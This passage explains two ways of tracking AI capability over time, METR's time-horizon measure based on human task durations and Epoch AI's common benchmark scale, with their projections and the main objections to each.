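The 170 tasks ranged from picking out a type of file, which takes about three seconds, to projects of up to 30 hours. People spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

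This method addresses three earlier difficulties. Most people understand minutes of human work more easily than a percentage on an unfamiliar test. The scale has no maximum, because researchers can keep adding longer tasks. They can also compare GPT-2 with o3 on the same scale, whereas almost any single benchmark would be too hard for GPT-2 or too easy for o3.

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching that length was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 continued. If task length doubles every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes, it reaches about 14 hours by December 2026. Leading models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which is consistent with this projection.

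"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" credits a 2023 proposal by Richard Ngo with the idea of measuring AI by task length, and says that Carlsmith and Cotra had discussed similar concepts. For its statistical method, it cites item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers. Its curve has the same form as the Elo formula, with a task in place of an opponent. But the paper cites none of the chess or speech forecasts, so this similarity in method is not evidence that they influenced it.

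A model's time horizon depends on whose working times are used to measure task length. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At one doubling every 207 days, models would reach a given horizon roughly 16 to 28 months later if maintainers' times were used, though the slope of the trend could stay the same.

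A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, is four to six times shorter for 80% success than for 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that, with a fourfold gap, it would take 14 months for a model to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that today's best model completes half the time.

The same paper raises a more basic objection, that human time is an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for machines. AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and they quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate, which supports the measure for this kind of software work. But METR also found that the horizon can differ by a large factor for other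 kinds of tasks.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer scores them automatically, no other people are involved, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. The rate of improvement may therefore apply to real work better than the horizon itself. Extending the series will be expensive because it requires paying skilled people to complete month-long tasks.

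### Epoch AI's common scale

The research group Epoch AI, with funding from Google DeepMind, kept the percentage scores and joined them together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

Score = σ(α × (C − D))

where α depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if others link their tests, much as a chain of games connects two chess players who never met. The paper makes the comparison itself, noting that chess puzzles can have Elo ratings as well as players.

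The formula also shows how saturation hides progress. WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so their predicted scores are 83% and 93%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.6 and the same α, the same two models would score 27% and 51%, a gap of 24 points instead of 10.

When one benchmark saturates, a harder one can continue the series, provided enough models have been tested on both. Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, because scores contain little information about how hard a test is when nearly every model fails it. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

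The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. The researchers converted capability into METR's time horizons (the two matched fairly closely, with an R² of 0.85) and projected a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. METR's long-run trend, starting from o3, gives a little over three working weeks for the same month. Most of the difference arises because horizons double every four to five months on Epoch AI's trend and every seven months on METR's.

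The main objection is that no single number can describe a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images. The researchers accept this, but reply that one number still predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average. *Messier* (2026), which used results on individual tasks, ranked 74 models in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.84. However, agreement between two sets of benchmark results doesn't show that either predicts how useful a model is at work.

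The choice of tests also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even with no change in the models. The collection probably also contains too much mathematics and reasoning compared with ordinary jobs. Users can choose or weight the benchmarks to suit their purpose, but they have to defend that choice.

With a long series, forecasters can look for changes of pace, which Grace had found alongside jumps in other technologies. In Epoch AI's data, progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, and METR's time horizons suggest a similar acceleration that year. In simulations, the detection method usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.
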